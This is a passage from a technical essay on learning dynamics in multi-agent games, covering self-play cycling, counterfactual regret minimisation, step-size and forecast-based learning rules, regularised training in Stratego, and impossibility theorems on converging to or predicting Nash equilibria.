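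Developers can see the rotation by recording each agent's action probabilities in a fixed set of situations. Row's probabilities lag Column's by a quarter of a lap. The swings stay the same size on an orbit, grow in an outward spiral and shrink when there is enough exploration. A small lap takes about 6.3/η updates, so at η = 0.01, saving a checkpoint every 630 updates would record the agents at nearly the same point each time and make them appear to have settled. An outward spiral also lowers the policy's entropy, which developers may mistake for growing confidence in a good strategy.

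Matches between saved checkpoints are a better test if the checkpoints vary in age. In the table of the loop, Row's policy from stage 1 earns 0.36 per round against Column's much newer policy from stage 7, but loses 0.36 per round to Column's policy from stage 3. The current Row never loses to Column's policy from a quarter of a lap earlier, and usually beats it. A team that tests each agent only against recent opponents could therefore see steady improvement indefinitely while the agents cycle through the same policies.

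*ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, plotted win rates between its checkpoints in this way. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but the order was not perfectly consistent. A policy could be strong against recent opponents and still vulnerable to an older style, which a single rating for each checkpoint would not show.

Erratic win rates during training can come from too little data as well as from agents cycling. *SkyNet* (2026) reports early self-play runs whose win rates swung between 0.25 and 0.875. The swings disappeared after the researchers increased the number of games per iteration from 4 to 32, added a pool of opponents and changed the search schedule. Because they made all three changes, the original swings could have come from cycling, too little data or both. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) separates uncertainty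 about a given checkpoint's strength from differences between whole training runs. Playing more evaluation games reduces only the uncertainty about the checkpoint.

Cycling is also not a serious problem in every game. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents for a card game trained either against their current policy or against a mixture of older checkpoints. With the same algorithm, the first group won 43.5 percent of games against the strongest scripted opponent and the second won 40.6 percent. Some of the training time against older checkpoints was apparently wasted on mistakes the agent had already learned to exploit. But the test used fixed opponents, so it doesn't show which group would be harder to beat for a new agent trained specifically against it.

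To test for chaos, a developer can copy a training run, change one parameter very slightly in one copy, and continue both with the same random numbers. The distance between their policies grows roughly in proportion to time on regular orbits and exponentially in chaos, until it is as large as the policies' own swings. If the growth is exponential, the developer can use its rate to estimate how far ahead the policy can be predicted. Beyond that point, the developer can run many copies and report how often each kind of policy appears.

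## Choosing a learning rule that settles, and the limits of any rule

A developer who finds cycling in the training logs can change the learning rule. Agents may settle if the developer deploys an average of their past policies, varies their step sizes, has each agent respond to a forecast of what its opponent will do, or pulls their policies towards a reference policy. Each remedy has a convergence proof for some class of games, most often two-player zero-sum games. No practical rule has a convergence proof for all games, and several theorems limit what any rule could achieve.

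### Averaging: counterfactual regret minimisation

In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies of no-regret learners approach equilibrium even while the latest policies cycle. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007 to compute such averages in games like poker, which have far too many complete plans to list. CFR keeps regret totals for each information state, meaning everything a player knows at a decision, such as its own cards and the betting so far. For information state *I* and action *a*, one iteration is

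*R*(*I*, *a*) ← *R*(*I*, *a*) + *v*(*I*, *a*) − *v*(*I*)

π(*a* | *I*) = max(*R*(*I*, *a*), 0) / Σ_b max(*R*(*I*, *b*), 0)

Here *v*(*I*, *a*) is the player's expected payoff from taking *a* at *I* and then following its current policy, and *v*(*I*) is its expected payoff from following that policy at *I* as well. Both are weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's actions would lead to *I* if the player tried to get there. If a player facing a bet has regret totals of 1 for folding, 3 for calling and −2 for raising, it folds 25 percent of the time, calls 75 percent and never raises.

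With these weights, regret in the whole game never exceeds the sum of the positive local regrets at all the information states. Each local regret grows only in proportion to √*T*, so average regret approaches zero. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a variant of CFR to solve two-player limit hold'em poker to within a thousandth of a big blind per game.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tests CFR, several of its refinements and fictitious play on small board games in which players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. The table gives exploitability after 512 iterations.

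| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Best refinement of CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0006 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

Dark Hex is the exception because its first player has a pure strategy that always wins, so the algorithms have no mixture to find.

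CFR in this form needs a table entry for every information state, and even these small games have 6 to 27 million. Neural versions replace the table with a network, but the most direct one must reweight whole games by how likely they were, which makes its training signal very noisy.

### Varying the step size

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso (2002) proposed the principle "win or learn fast", or WoLF. An agent takes small steps while it is winning and large ones while it is losing:

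d*x*/d*t* = ℓ · ∂*u*(*x*, *y*)/∂*x*, where ℓ = ℓ_min if *u*(*x*, *y*) > *u*(*x**, *y*) and ℓ_max otherwise

Here *x* and *y* are the two agents' policies and *x** is an equilibrium strategy, so "winning" means earning more than *x** would against the same opponent.

In matching pennies, this turns the closed loops into an inward spiral. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which Row's and Column's probabilities of Heads exceed one half. Row's expected payoff is 4*ab*, so Row wins on average when *a* and *b* have the same sign.

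1. Start with *a* = 0 and *b* above 0. Row's probability of Heads rises, so Row begins to win. Row therefore moves slowly and Column quickly.
2. At these speeds, ℓ_max*a*² + ℓ_min*b*² stays constant, so the path is part of an ellipse.
3. When *b* reaches 0, *a* equals √(ℓ_min/ℓ_max) times the starting value of *b*.
4. Column now begins to win, the agents swap speeds, and the next quarter of the lap shrinks the distance by the same factor.

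Each full cycle around the equilibrium multiplies the agents' distance from it by (ℓ_min/ℓ_max)². If agents learn twice as fast when losing as when winning, each cycle cuts the distance to a quarter.

Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* lists the assumptions behind WoLF's guarantee: there are at most two players with at most two actions each, the steps are infinitesimally small, and the agent can see its opponent's mixed strategy. Bowling and Veloso also gave a more practical version of WoLF, but supported it only with experiments.

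Conitzer and Sandholm's own algorithm drops all four assumptions. Each agent computes an equilibrium from the payoff table before play starts, and initially assumes that the others are playing it. If their action frequencies stray too far from it, the agent tests whether they are playing fixed strategies and, if so, learns a best response. If they are not, the agent forgets everything and returns to the equilibrium. The tests become stricter over time and use longer samples, so that chance does not keep triggering restarts. The agents provably converge when they play each other in any finite repeated game, but only if they all compute the same equilibrium at the start. The convergence is therefore not evidence that agents discover equilibrium through experience.

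### Responding to a forecast

The game *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* illustrates the effect of a forecast. One agent chooses *x* to minimize *xy*, and the other chooses *y* to maximize it. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. Matching pennies has the same form if *x* and *y* measure how far above or below one half each player's probability of choosing heads is.

With step size η, plain simultaneous gradient steps are

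*x* ← *x* − η*y*, *y* ← *y* + η*x*

Squaring and adding the new values gives (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²), so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, after 1,000 steps the agents are 1.01^500 ≈ 145 times as far from equilibrium as they started.

Now let each agent respond to where the other is about to be. The *x* agent expects *y* to become *y* + η*x*, and the *y* agent expects *x* to become *x* − η*y*:

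*x* ← *x* − η(*y* + η*x*) = (1 − η²)*x* − η*y*

*y* ← *y* + η(*x* − η*y*) = (1 − η²)*y* + η*x*

The rotation is the same as before, but each number now also shrinks by a fraction η² per step. A large *x* drives *y* up, which makes a large *x* worse for the agent that chooses it, so an agent that anticipates this response has a reason to reduce *x* immediately. At η = 0.1, the forecast moves the agents inward by about 1 percent per step and the plain step moves them outward by about 0.5 percent, so the distance falls by about 0.5 percent.

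Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser introduced this rule in 2010 as gradient ascent with policy prediction, and proved convergence for games with two players and two actions each. It requires each agent to know the other's payoffs. The optimistic gradient method avoids this by assuming that the last change will repeat:

*x* ← *x* − η(2*y* − *y*_prev), *y* ← *y* + η(2*x* − *x*_prev)

Starting at a distance of 1, with η = 0.1, the distances are:

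| Steps | Plain | Agents take turns | Policy prediction | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.97–1.03 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 12.0 | 0.97–1.03 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 0.97–1.03 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

(In the "take turns" column, *y* responds to the already updated *x*. This small implementation detail is enough to turn the outward spiral into a closed loop.)

A forecast has to reach more than about half a step ahead to overcome the outward drift. The optimistic method also stops working in this game when the step size η exceeds 1/√3 (about 0.58). It converges in every two-player zero-sum matrix game if the step size is small enough. The latest policy itself converges, so the agents do not need to store an average.

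Sampled rewards make the method harder to use. If two successive gradient estimates have independent errors with equal variance, the combination 2*g* − *g*_prev has five times the variance of one estimate. The method relies on the change between successive gradients, which is only about η times as large as the gradient itself, so noise can easily hide it.

Forecasts also improve fictitious play. In anticipatory fictitious play, Row works out Column's best response to Row's average strategy, adds that response to Column's average as if Column had already played it, and plays a best response to the result. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, which introduced the rule, proves that the averages converge in every two-player zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, the error after *t* rounds falls in proportion to 1/*t*, whereas ordinary fictitious play with random tie-breaking does no better than 1/√*t*.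 Ignoring constants, reducing the error to a hundredth therefore takes roughly 100 rounds instead of 10,000.

Each anticipatory round needs two best-response calculations instead of one. When both rules were given the same number of calculations in 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player, anticipation was ahead in half of the games after about six calculations and in essentially all of them after 130.

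### Pulling policies towards a reference

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy ρ, often the uniform one. Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced a rule of this type, magnetic mirror descent, in 2023. If *q*(*a*) is the current value of action *a*, the new policy is the π that maximises

Σ_a π(*a*) *q*(*a*) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

where π_t is the current policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The α term pulls the policy towards the reference, and the η term limits the size of the update. Setting the derivatives equal across actions gives

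π_new(*a*) ∝ [π_t(*a*) · ρ(*a*)^(αη) · exp(η*q*(*a*))]^(1/(1 + αη))

With α = 0, this is multiplicative weights. In matching pennies with a uniform reference, the only change is that each round also divides both agents' log-odds by 1 + αη. Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies the distance by

√(1 + η²) / (1 + αη)

which is below 1 when α is more than about η/2.

With a fixed α and a uniform reference, the agents settle at a quantal response equilibrium. Developers can bring them closer to the Nash equilibrium by shrinking α and η together, or by moving the reference.

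DeepNash learned the board game Stratego with regularised Nash dynamics, a rule that penalises agents for moving away from a reference policy. Once the agents settle, their new policy becomes the reference, and training repeats. In the *xy* game, if the reference starts at a distance of 1 from equilibrium and the penalty is quadratic with α = 0.5, the agents settle at a distance of α/√(1 + α²) = 0.447 in the first round. By the tenth round the distance is 0.0003, although α never changes.

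DeepMind (2022) stated that the play of its Stratego agent, DeepNash, converges to a Nash equilibrium. According to *Stratego Master*, DeepNash won 97.1 percent of 800 games against the strongest Stratego programs on one online platform and 84 percent against the platform's human experts. These win rates do not show that its play converges, because Stratego is far too large for anyone to calculate DeepNash's exploitability.

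### Performance in large games

Rudolph and colleagues compared learning rules by exact exploitability, using five games small enough for the calculation: the four above and a version of Liar's Dice. They tested neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle (the original PSRO) and CFR, along with DeepNash's rule and three generic policy-gradient methods. These three were magnetic mirror descent and two single-agent reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and PPG.

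For each of the 35 combinations of game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then retrained the best five settings with ten new seeds each. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. They measured exploitability as half of NashConv, which is what a perfect opponent would earn per game on average if it played each side half the time.

The three policy-gradient methods did best, with about equal results. DeepNash's rule and neural fictitious play sometimes came close, while the neural version of CFR was never competitive. PSRO occasionally found an equilibrium in Dark Hex but otherwise did poorly. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability across settings was between 0.99 and 1, so a perfect opponent would have won nearly every game.

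A likely reason why earlier studies found policy gradients weak is that they used too little entropy bonus. The best weights on average were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf PPO implementation may therefore get the cycling that the theory predicts, even though the same algorithm does well with another setting. (These implementations rescale the estimated advantage of each action before adding the bonus, so a forecaster cannot put the weight straight into the quantal response formula.)

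Agents that performed relatively well were still some way from equilibrium. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues estimated the exploitability of magnetic mirror descent at about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, where the opponent therefore wins about 60 percent of games. All the algorithms were apparently still improving at 10 million steps, and four of the five games are quite similar, so the ranking may not hold with longer training or in other games.

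*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) applied regularised policy gradients to full-size Stratego, which has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. Its agent, Ataraxos, starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both. When the regularisation was reduced too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its policy became nearly deterministic, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. When it was reduced too slowly, the agent remained weak.

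Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the agent would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, the agent won 38 of 40 games against attendees. The main training run took one week on 16 graphics processors and cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's.

This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the equilibrium model. Ataraxos draws its moves and starting arrangements at random, as an equilibrium strategy in Stratego would, and a strong human who was trying to exploit it mostly failed. But KataGo also beat every human before researchers trained an opponent specifically against it, and a human has far less chance of finding a flaw in 20 games than a trained exploiter has in millions.

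Generals.io provides similar evidence. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for this real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play, on four graphics processors over seven days. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The strongest version for deployment was consistently a running average of the network's parameters, weighted towards recent values. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues found that such an average performed at least as well as the latest network and varied less between runs. The proofs about average policies do not cover this method, because averaging networks' parameters is different from averaging their action probabilities.

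### Rules that ignore the other agents' payoffs

Outside two-player zero-sum games, agents' ignorance of each other's payoffs limits what a learning rule can guarantee. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's changes to its policy depend on its own payoffs and on how everyone plays, but not on the others' payoffs. Nearly all reinforcement learning agents use uncoupled rules, since they see only their own rewards. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that such rules cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even when the equilibrium is unique. Their theorem applies to smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on the current policies, and it assumes that a linear approximation determines stability near the equilibrium.

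Jordan's three-player game shows why. Agent 1 wants to match agent 2, agent 2 wants to match agent 3, and agent 3 wants to differ from agent 1.

1. A rule that converges in every game has to keep agents still once they are at an equilibrium.
2. Agent 1 is indifferent whenever agent 2 plays Heads half the time. For any policies of agents 1 and 3 near one half, a small change to the payoffs of agents 2 and 3 makes those policies part of an equilibrium.
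3. Agent 1 cannot see this change. It therefore has to stay still whenever agent 2 is at one half, whatever agents 1 and 3 are doing.
4. Close to the half-half equilibrium, agent 1's speed is thus proportional to agent 2's distance from one half. In the same way, agent 2's speed depends only on agent 3's distance, and agent 3's only on agent 1's.
5. Small departures then change like exp(λ*t*), where λ³ is a fixed real number. If that number is not zero, its three cube roots are evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane. At least one has a positive real part, so some departures grow.

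The argument doesn't apply within two-player zero-sum games. In these games, an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's, so the hidden change in step 2 is impossible. Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm also avoids the theorem, because it computes an equilibrium from everyone's payoffs and is therefore coupled.

Emmanouil-Vasileios Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under a large family of continuous-time no-regret rules, an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby policies only if every agent has a unique best response there. No mixed equilibrium meets this condition. The family includes the continuous versions of multiplicative weights and gradient ascent, but not rules with forecasts or regularisation.

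### What memory and randomness restore

An agent that remembers its opponents' earlier policies can extrapolate from them without knowing anyone's payoffs. However, the one-step extrapolation of the optimistic method barely helps in Jordan's game. If the payoffs are scaled so that each agent's gradient equals the distance between one half and the probability played by the agent it is trying to match or avoid, plain gradient steps of size 0.01 double the distance from equilibrium about every 140 steps, and the extrapolation barely changes this. The agents in Jordan's game would spiral outward even with infinitely small steps, whereas the outward drift in the *xy* game comes only from the finite step size, so a small correction outweighs it.

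With a longer extrapolation, in which each agent assumes that the last change will repeat 75 times, the linear approximation predicts that small departures die out. This works only if the number of repetitions times the step size is between about 0.5 and 1 in these payoff units, so doubling or halving all the payoffs makes the same agents unstable again.

Sarah Toonsi and Jeff Shamma proved in 2023 that for any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some gradient rule with internal memory converges to that equilibrium from nearby. They also proved that every such rule fails to converge in some game with a unique equilibrium of this type. Tuning a forecast until one environment settles is therefore weak evidence that the next one will settle.

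Randomness can produce convergence without such tuning, but it may take extremely long. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that agents that remember two rounds can find a pure equilibrium in any game that has one:

1. If the last two rounds had the same outcome and your action was a best response to the others, repeat it.
2. Otherwise, choose an action uniformly at random.

Once the agents play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, none of them ever changes its action again. From any other situation, they have some chance of playing one twice in a row, so they eventually will. The rule is uncoupled, since each agent checks only its own payoff.

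This search is random and does not tend to move towards an equilibrium. Two agents with ten actions each and one pure equilibrium need on the order of 10,000 rounds, because they must hit the equilibrium twice in a row, with a 1 in 100 chance each time. Five such agents need about ten billion rounds. For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that longer memories can keep the agents near an equilibrium in most rounds, though not all.

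### When equilibria form a loop

Jason Milionis and colleagues (2023) constructed a game with two players and three actions each whose equilibria form a closed loop. They proved that no continuous, deterministic rule, even a coupled one, converges to these equilibria in a strong sense. Convergence in this sense requires that the rule leave every equilibrium in place, and that some continuous measure of progress improves whenever play is not at an equilibrium and is equal at all equilibria in the same connected set.

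*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of a closely related result. Suppose a rule meets these conditions.

1. After enough steps, it has moved every possible starting point into a thin band around the loop, while the points on the loop have not moved.
2. The space of all policies has no holes, so one can continuously shrink the loop to a single point within that space.
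3. Applying the rule to every stage of this shrinking gives a way to shrink the loop to a point while staying inside the band.
4. That is impossible, because the band has a hole in the middle.

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out two ways around the theorem of Milionis and colleagues. First, the game is degenerate because its loop depends on exact numerical coincidences in the payoffs, which almost all games lack. Second, even in this game, a rule can move straight towards one chosen equilibrium from every starting point, if it does not have to leave the other equilibria in place. Such a rule is unrealistic as a model of learning, because the agents would have to know the equilibrium before they started.

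### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard. PPAD is the class of search problems that can be efficiently converted into finding a Nash equilibrium. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, building on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, proved that even the two-player problem is as hard as any in the class. If an algorithm could solve it in time at most polynomial in the size of the payoff table, every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time. P would then equal PPAD, which most researchers doubt.

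This limits learning because anyone can simulate a learning rule. If every update were fast to compute and the agents always came close to equilibrium within polynomially many rounds, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for finding approximate equilibria. So unless P = PPAD, every deterministic rule with fast updates must, in some games, take more than polynomially many rounds to come close to equilibrium or never do so. Two-player zero-sum games are exempt, because linear programming solves them quickly.

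The hardness result leaves open whether a rule with fast updates could converge in every game given unlimited time. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is also impossible unless P = PPAD, and they proved three weaker results.

The first concerns rules that move in a straight line from any starting point to an equilibrium. The researchers show how to find every equilibrium on a given line quickly, so a fast way to compute such a rule's direction would give a fast way to find an equilibrium.

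They also constructed a more complicated rule that leaves every equilibrium in place. If a game has a unique equilibrium, the rule always moves straight towards it. If there are several, the direction it takes from a random point almost never points at any of them. Computing that direction quickly would therefore give a fast randomised test for whether an equilibrium is unique. That problem is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm.

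The third result is the most relevant to training. Suppose a rule has fast updates, always reaches an equilibrium after finitely many steps, and has a score that is fast to compute and improves at every step until then. Finding an equilibrium would then be a local search problem, solved by moving to better points until no step improves the score. PPAD would collapse into a smaller class, CLS, which few researchers expect. Such a rule and score are therefore unlikely to exist for all games. A falling exploitability curve can show progress in a particular run, but developers cannot count on seeing one in general.

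The full conjecture may be hard to prove. Biggar and colleagues show that if P and PPAD differ, a proof can't rely only on querying a hypothetical convergent rule at polynomially many points and extracting an equilibrium from the results. This is because a rule could return uninformative values at those points and still converge from every starting point.

The conjecture would not affect rules designed for easier classes of games, such as zero-sum or potential games. It also does not exclude random search or rules that do a lot of computation, as Conitzer and Sandholm's does to find its initial equilibrium.

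### Local equilibria in neural networks

When an agent learns by adjusting a neural network's parameters, training can usually establish only that no small change to them helps, which does not guarantee a best response. Researchers therefore often aim for a local equilibrium, where no agent can improve its payoff to first order by slightly changing its own parameters.

Soleymani and colleagues show that the problem of loops also arises here. In their simplest example, two players choose *x* and *y* between −2 and 2, and the first player receives

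(*x*² + *y*² − 1)² · (1 + *y*² − *x*²)

while the second receives the negative of this. The local equilibria are the whole unit circle and the point at its centre. A second example uses only a quadratic payoff, with three numbers per player, and has a loop of six line segments and one isolated point. For approximate local equilibria, the obstacle survives small changes to the payoffs, so it doesn't depend on an exact coincidence as the game of Milionis and colleagues does.

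In such games, no continuous deterministic rule can leave every local equilibrium in place and also bring all starting points uniformly close to the set of local equilibria. This result covers gradient steps, momentum, changing step sizes and the optimistic method, but not random or discontinuous rules, rules that select one local equilibrium, or rules that keep moving along the set.

But the uniformity requirement is very demanding. A continuous rule cannot meet it even in a coordination game with two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium, because the rule would have to split a connected set of starting points into three separate groups while leaving all three equilibria in place. Yet agents that follow the replicator equation in that game reach one of the pure equilibria from almost every starting point. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about where a typical training run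 will end.

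## Judging whether agents can learn to predict each other

Poor prediction might explain the cycles, since fictitious play uses a crude model of the opponent and most of the other learning rules so far use no model at all. If so, more sophisticated agents might reach equilibrium. The natural test case is a Bayesian agent. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy its opponent might follow over the whole repeated game. After every round it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and it always plays a best response to its current beliefs. Whether two such agents learn to predict each other depends almost entirely on their priors.

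### The grain-of-truth theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, 1993) consider Bayesian agents that play the same game infinitely often, see one another's actions and know their own payoffs. An agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually follow. If every agent's prior meets this condition, the agents eventually predict one another accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. More exactly, for any ε above zero, there is almost surely a round after which play has nearly the same probabilities as in an ε-equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

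The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Let *w* be the prior probability that Row gives to Column's actual strategy. Row's beliefs then give every history at least *w* times its true probability, whatever else Row considers possible.
2. Each bad forecast lowers the probability of the actual history under Row's beliefs, relative to its true probability. Step 1 limits how far this can go. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error in each forecast, the errors over the whole game add up to at most ln(1/*w*) on average.
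3. A finite total spread over infinitely many rounds means that the forecasts become accurate. Row's beliefs about the entire rest of the game also merge with the truth.
4. Row plays a best response to beliefs that are now nearly right about what will happen, and so does Column. But Row may still be wrong about how Column would react to moves that Row never makes.
5. Changing each agent's reactions to such moves into whatever its opponent expects leaves actual play almost the same. The changed strategies form an ε-equilibrium.

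Step 2 also shows how long learning could take. If *w* is one in a million, the errors add up to at most 13.8. Against an opponent with two actions, a forecast wrong by 10 percentage points adds at least 0.02 to this total, so Row should make at most about 690 such forecasts in the infinite game. Priors over neural networks would give the truth far less weight. If Row considered every setting of a million 16-bit parameters equally likely, the same bound would allow about 550 million bad forecasts, though Row might learn much sooner because many settings behave alike. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) proves that the error after *t* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, except in a share of rounds that tends to zero.

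A grain of truth is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) gives conditions that are both.

### Learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from Kalai and Lehrer's paper. Two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other follows one of the strategies *g*₀, *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, up to *g*_∞. An agent following *g*ₙ cooperates until *n* rounds have passed or the other agent has defected, and then defects forever.

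Any best response to such beliefs is one of these strategies. This is because once either agent has defected, the other will certainly defect from then on, so defecting is best. Until then, an agent only has to decide when to defect first. So if both priors give every *g*ₙ some weight, each prior contains a grain of truth.

Take the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let γ be 0.6. Suppose Row gives probability *c* to *g*_∞, half of the remainder to *g*₀, a quarter of it to *g*₁, and so on. Row then expects a total of about 3.21 + 4.29*c* from cooperating until Column defects and 4.5 + 2*c* from defecting immediately. Cooperating is better if *c* is above 9/16.

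If both agents start with *c* at 60 percent, both cooperate. As each sees the other cooperate, *c* rises to 75 percent after one round, 86 percent after two and 99.9 percent after ten. If both start at 50 percent, both defect in the first round, and from then on each correctly expects the other to defect.

In both cases, the agents learn to predict each other and play an equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees. But the payoffs and γ are the same in both, so a forecaster who knew only those could not predict which equilibrium the agents would reach.

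### When best responses fall outside the beliefs

Fictitious play is also a kind of Bayesian learning. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, notes that it is equivalent to playing a best response to a prior in which the opponent chooses each action with a fixed but unknown probability in every round. This prior contains no grain of truth, because two agents that both respond to such beliefs choose actions that depend on the history. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each agent were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

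The bound on forecasting errors confirms this. In matching pennies, each agent's forecasts under fictitious play settle near 50 percent, although the opponent's next action is certain. Each such forecast adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total error, which passes 13.8 after about 20 rounds and keeps rising. A developer can apply the same test to any agent that outputs explicit forecasts by adding up their divergence from the opponent's true action probabilities. If the total keeps rising at a steady rate, the agent's beliefs effectively rule out the opponent's actual strategy.

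Adding more hypotheses may not help. In an example from *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996), two agents play matching pennies and each considers three strategies possible: always Heads, always Tails, and a fair coin toss every round. Either agent could learn to predict any of the three. But a best response must use what the agent learns, and none of the three strategies reacts to past play, so neither agent considers the other's best responses possible. One best response for Row is to choose its first action according to its prior and then copy Column's first action in every later round. Column can likewise play the opposite of Row's first action in every later round.

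Suppose both open with Heads. From the second round on, Row shows Heads and Column shows Tails, so Column always wins. After two rounds, Row has seen Column show both Heads and Tails, which rules out the two constant strategies and leaves only the coin toss. Row remains certain that Column is tossing a fair coin, however long the run of Tails becomes. Against a fair coin every action is equally good, so Row has no reason to stop showing Heads.

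### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Nachbar proved that this problem is very general. Suppose that each agent treats some set of strategies as possible for the other. Four requirements on these sets look reasonable:

- **Learnability:** if both agents follow strategies in the sets, each learns to predict the other's play.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the sets include trivial variants of their members, such as the same strategy with Heads and Tails swapped, and any strategy available to one agent has a counterpart for the other.
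- **Purity:** for every strategy in a set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that only ever picks actions to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each agent has a best response to its beliefs, at least approximately, in the set that the other considers possible.

In matching pennies, no sets and beliefs meet all four. The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin.

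1. Take any deterministic strategy *s* in Row's set. Its evil twin is the strategy for Column that does the same calculation as *s* and then shows the opposite coin.
2. By caution and symmetry, the twin is in Column's set.
3. If Row followed *s* against the twin, it would lose every round. By learnability, Row would come to expect this. Continuing with *s* would then be worse than tossing a coin, which breaks even.
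4. A best response has to remain one after every history that the agent considers possible. So *s* was never a best response to Row's beliefs.
5. If a strategy that randomises is a best response, so is any deterministic strategy that picks only among the same actions. By purity, Row's set contains one, and step 4 rules it out. So nothing in Row's set is a best response.

The same conclusion holds for agents who are impatient enough in any game where neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. In some games, including matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, it holds however patient the agents are. The result does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant. The published version of the paper, Nachbar (2005), concludes that when the sets are learnable and rich enough, neither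 agent anticipates any of its opponent's best responses.

Sets defined by a limit on complexity, such as all strategies with a memory of *k* rounds, satisfy caution, symmetry and purity. A best response to learnable beliefs about such a set must therefore exceed the limit. If two agents use networks of the same size, and each could learn to predict anything the other's network might do, the theorem suggests that neither network would be large enough to play a best response to its predictions.

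No forecasting rule works against every strategy, so an agent cannot avoid the problem by treating every strategy as possible. For any rule, some opponent calculates the rule's forecast and shows Heads when the forecast gives Heads a probability of at most one half, and Tails otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

However, the learnability condition may be stronger than necessary. Norman (2022) shows that, for convergence, agents need only learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. This weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

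### Foster and Young's prediction loop

Nachbar's theorem allows agents to predict each other if their priors happen to fit together. Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games agents cannot learn to predict each other, whatever priors or other method of learning from past actions they use.

In their example, players A and B play matching pennies for snacks. A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. The prize is an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which coins they show. Each player knows its own tastes but not the other's. Suppose for now that each cares only about the current round.

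1. Over ten rounds B has alternated between Tails and Heads. A therefore expects Tails in round 11 and plans to show Tails.
2. If B predicts well, B expects A to show Tails and plans to show Heads.
3. A's prediction was therefore wrong. Any other pair of definite plans fails in the same way, because one of the players would want to switch.
4. So if both players predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. A rational player does this only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff.
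5. Suppose B expects A to show Heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

   0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake)

   where *u* is the value of each outcome to B.
6. B's forecast depends on past actions and on B's initial beliefs about A, so each history gives one such equation. If nature draws B's tastes from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy any given equation is zero. There are only countably many histories, so the probability that B is ever indifferent is also zero.

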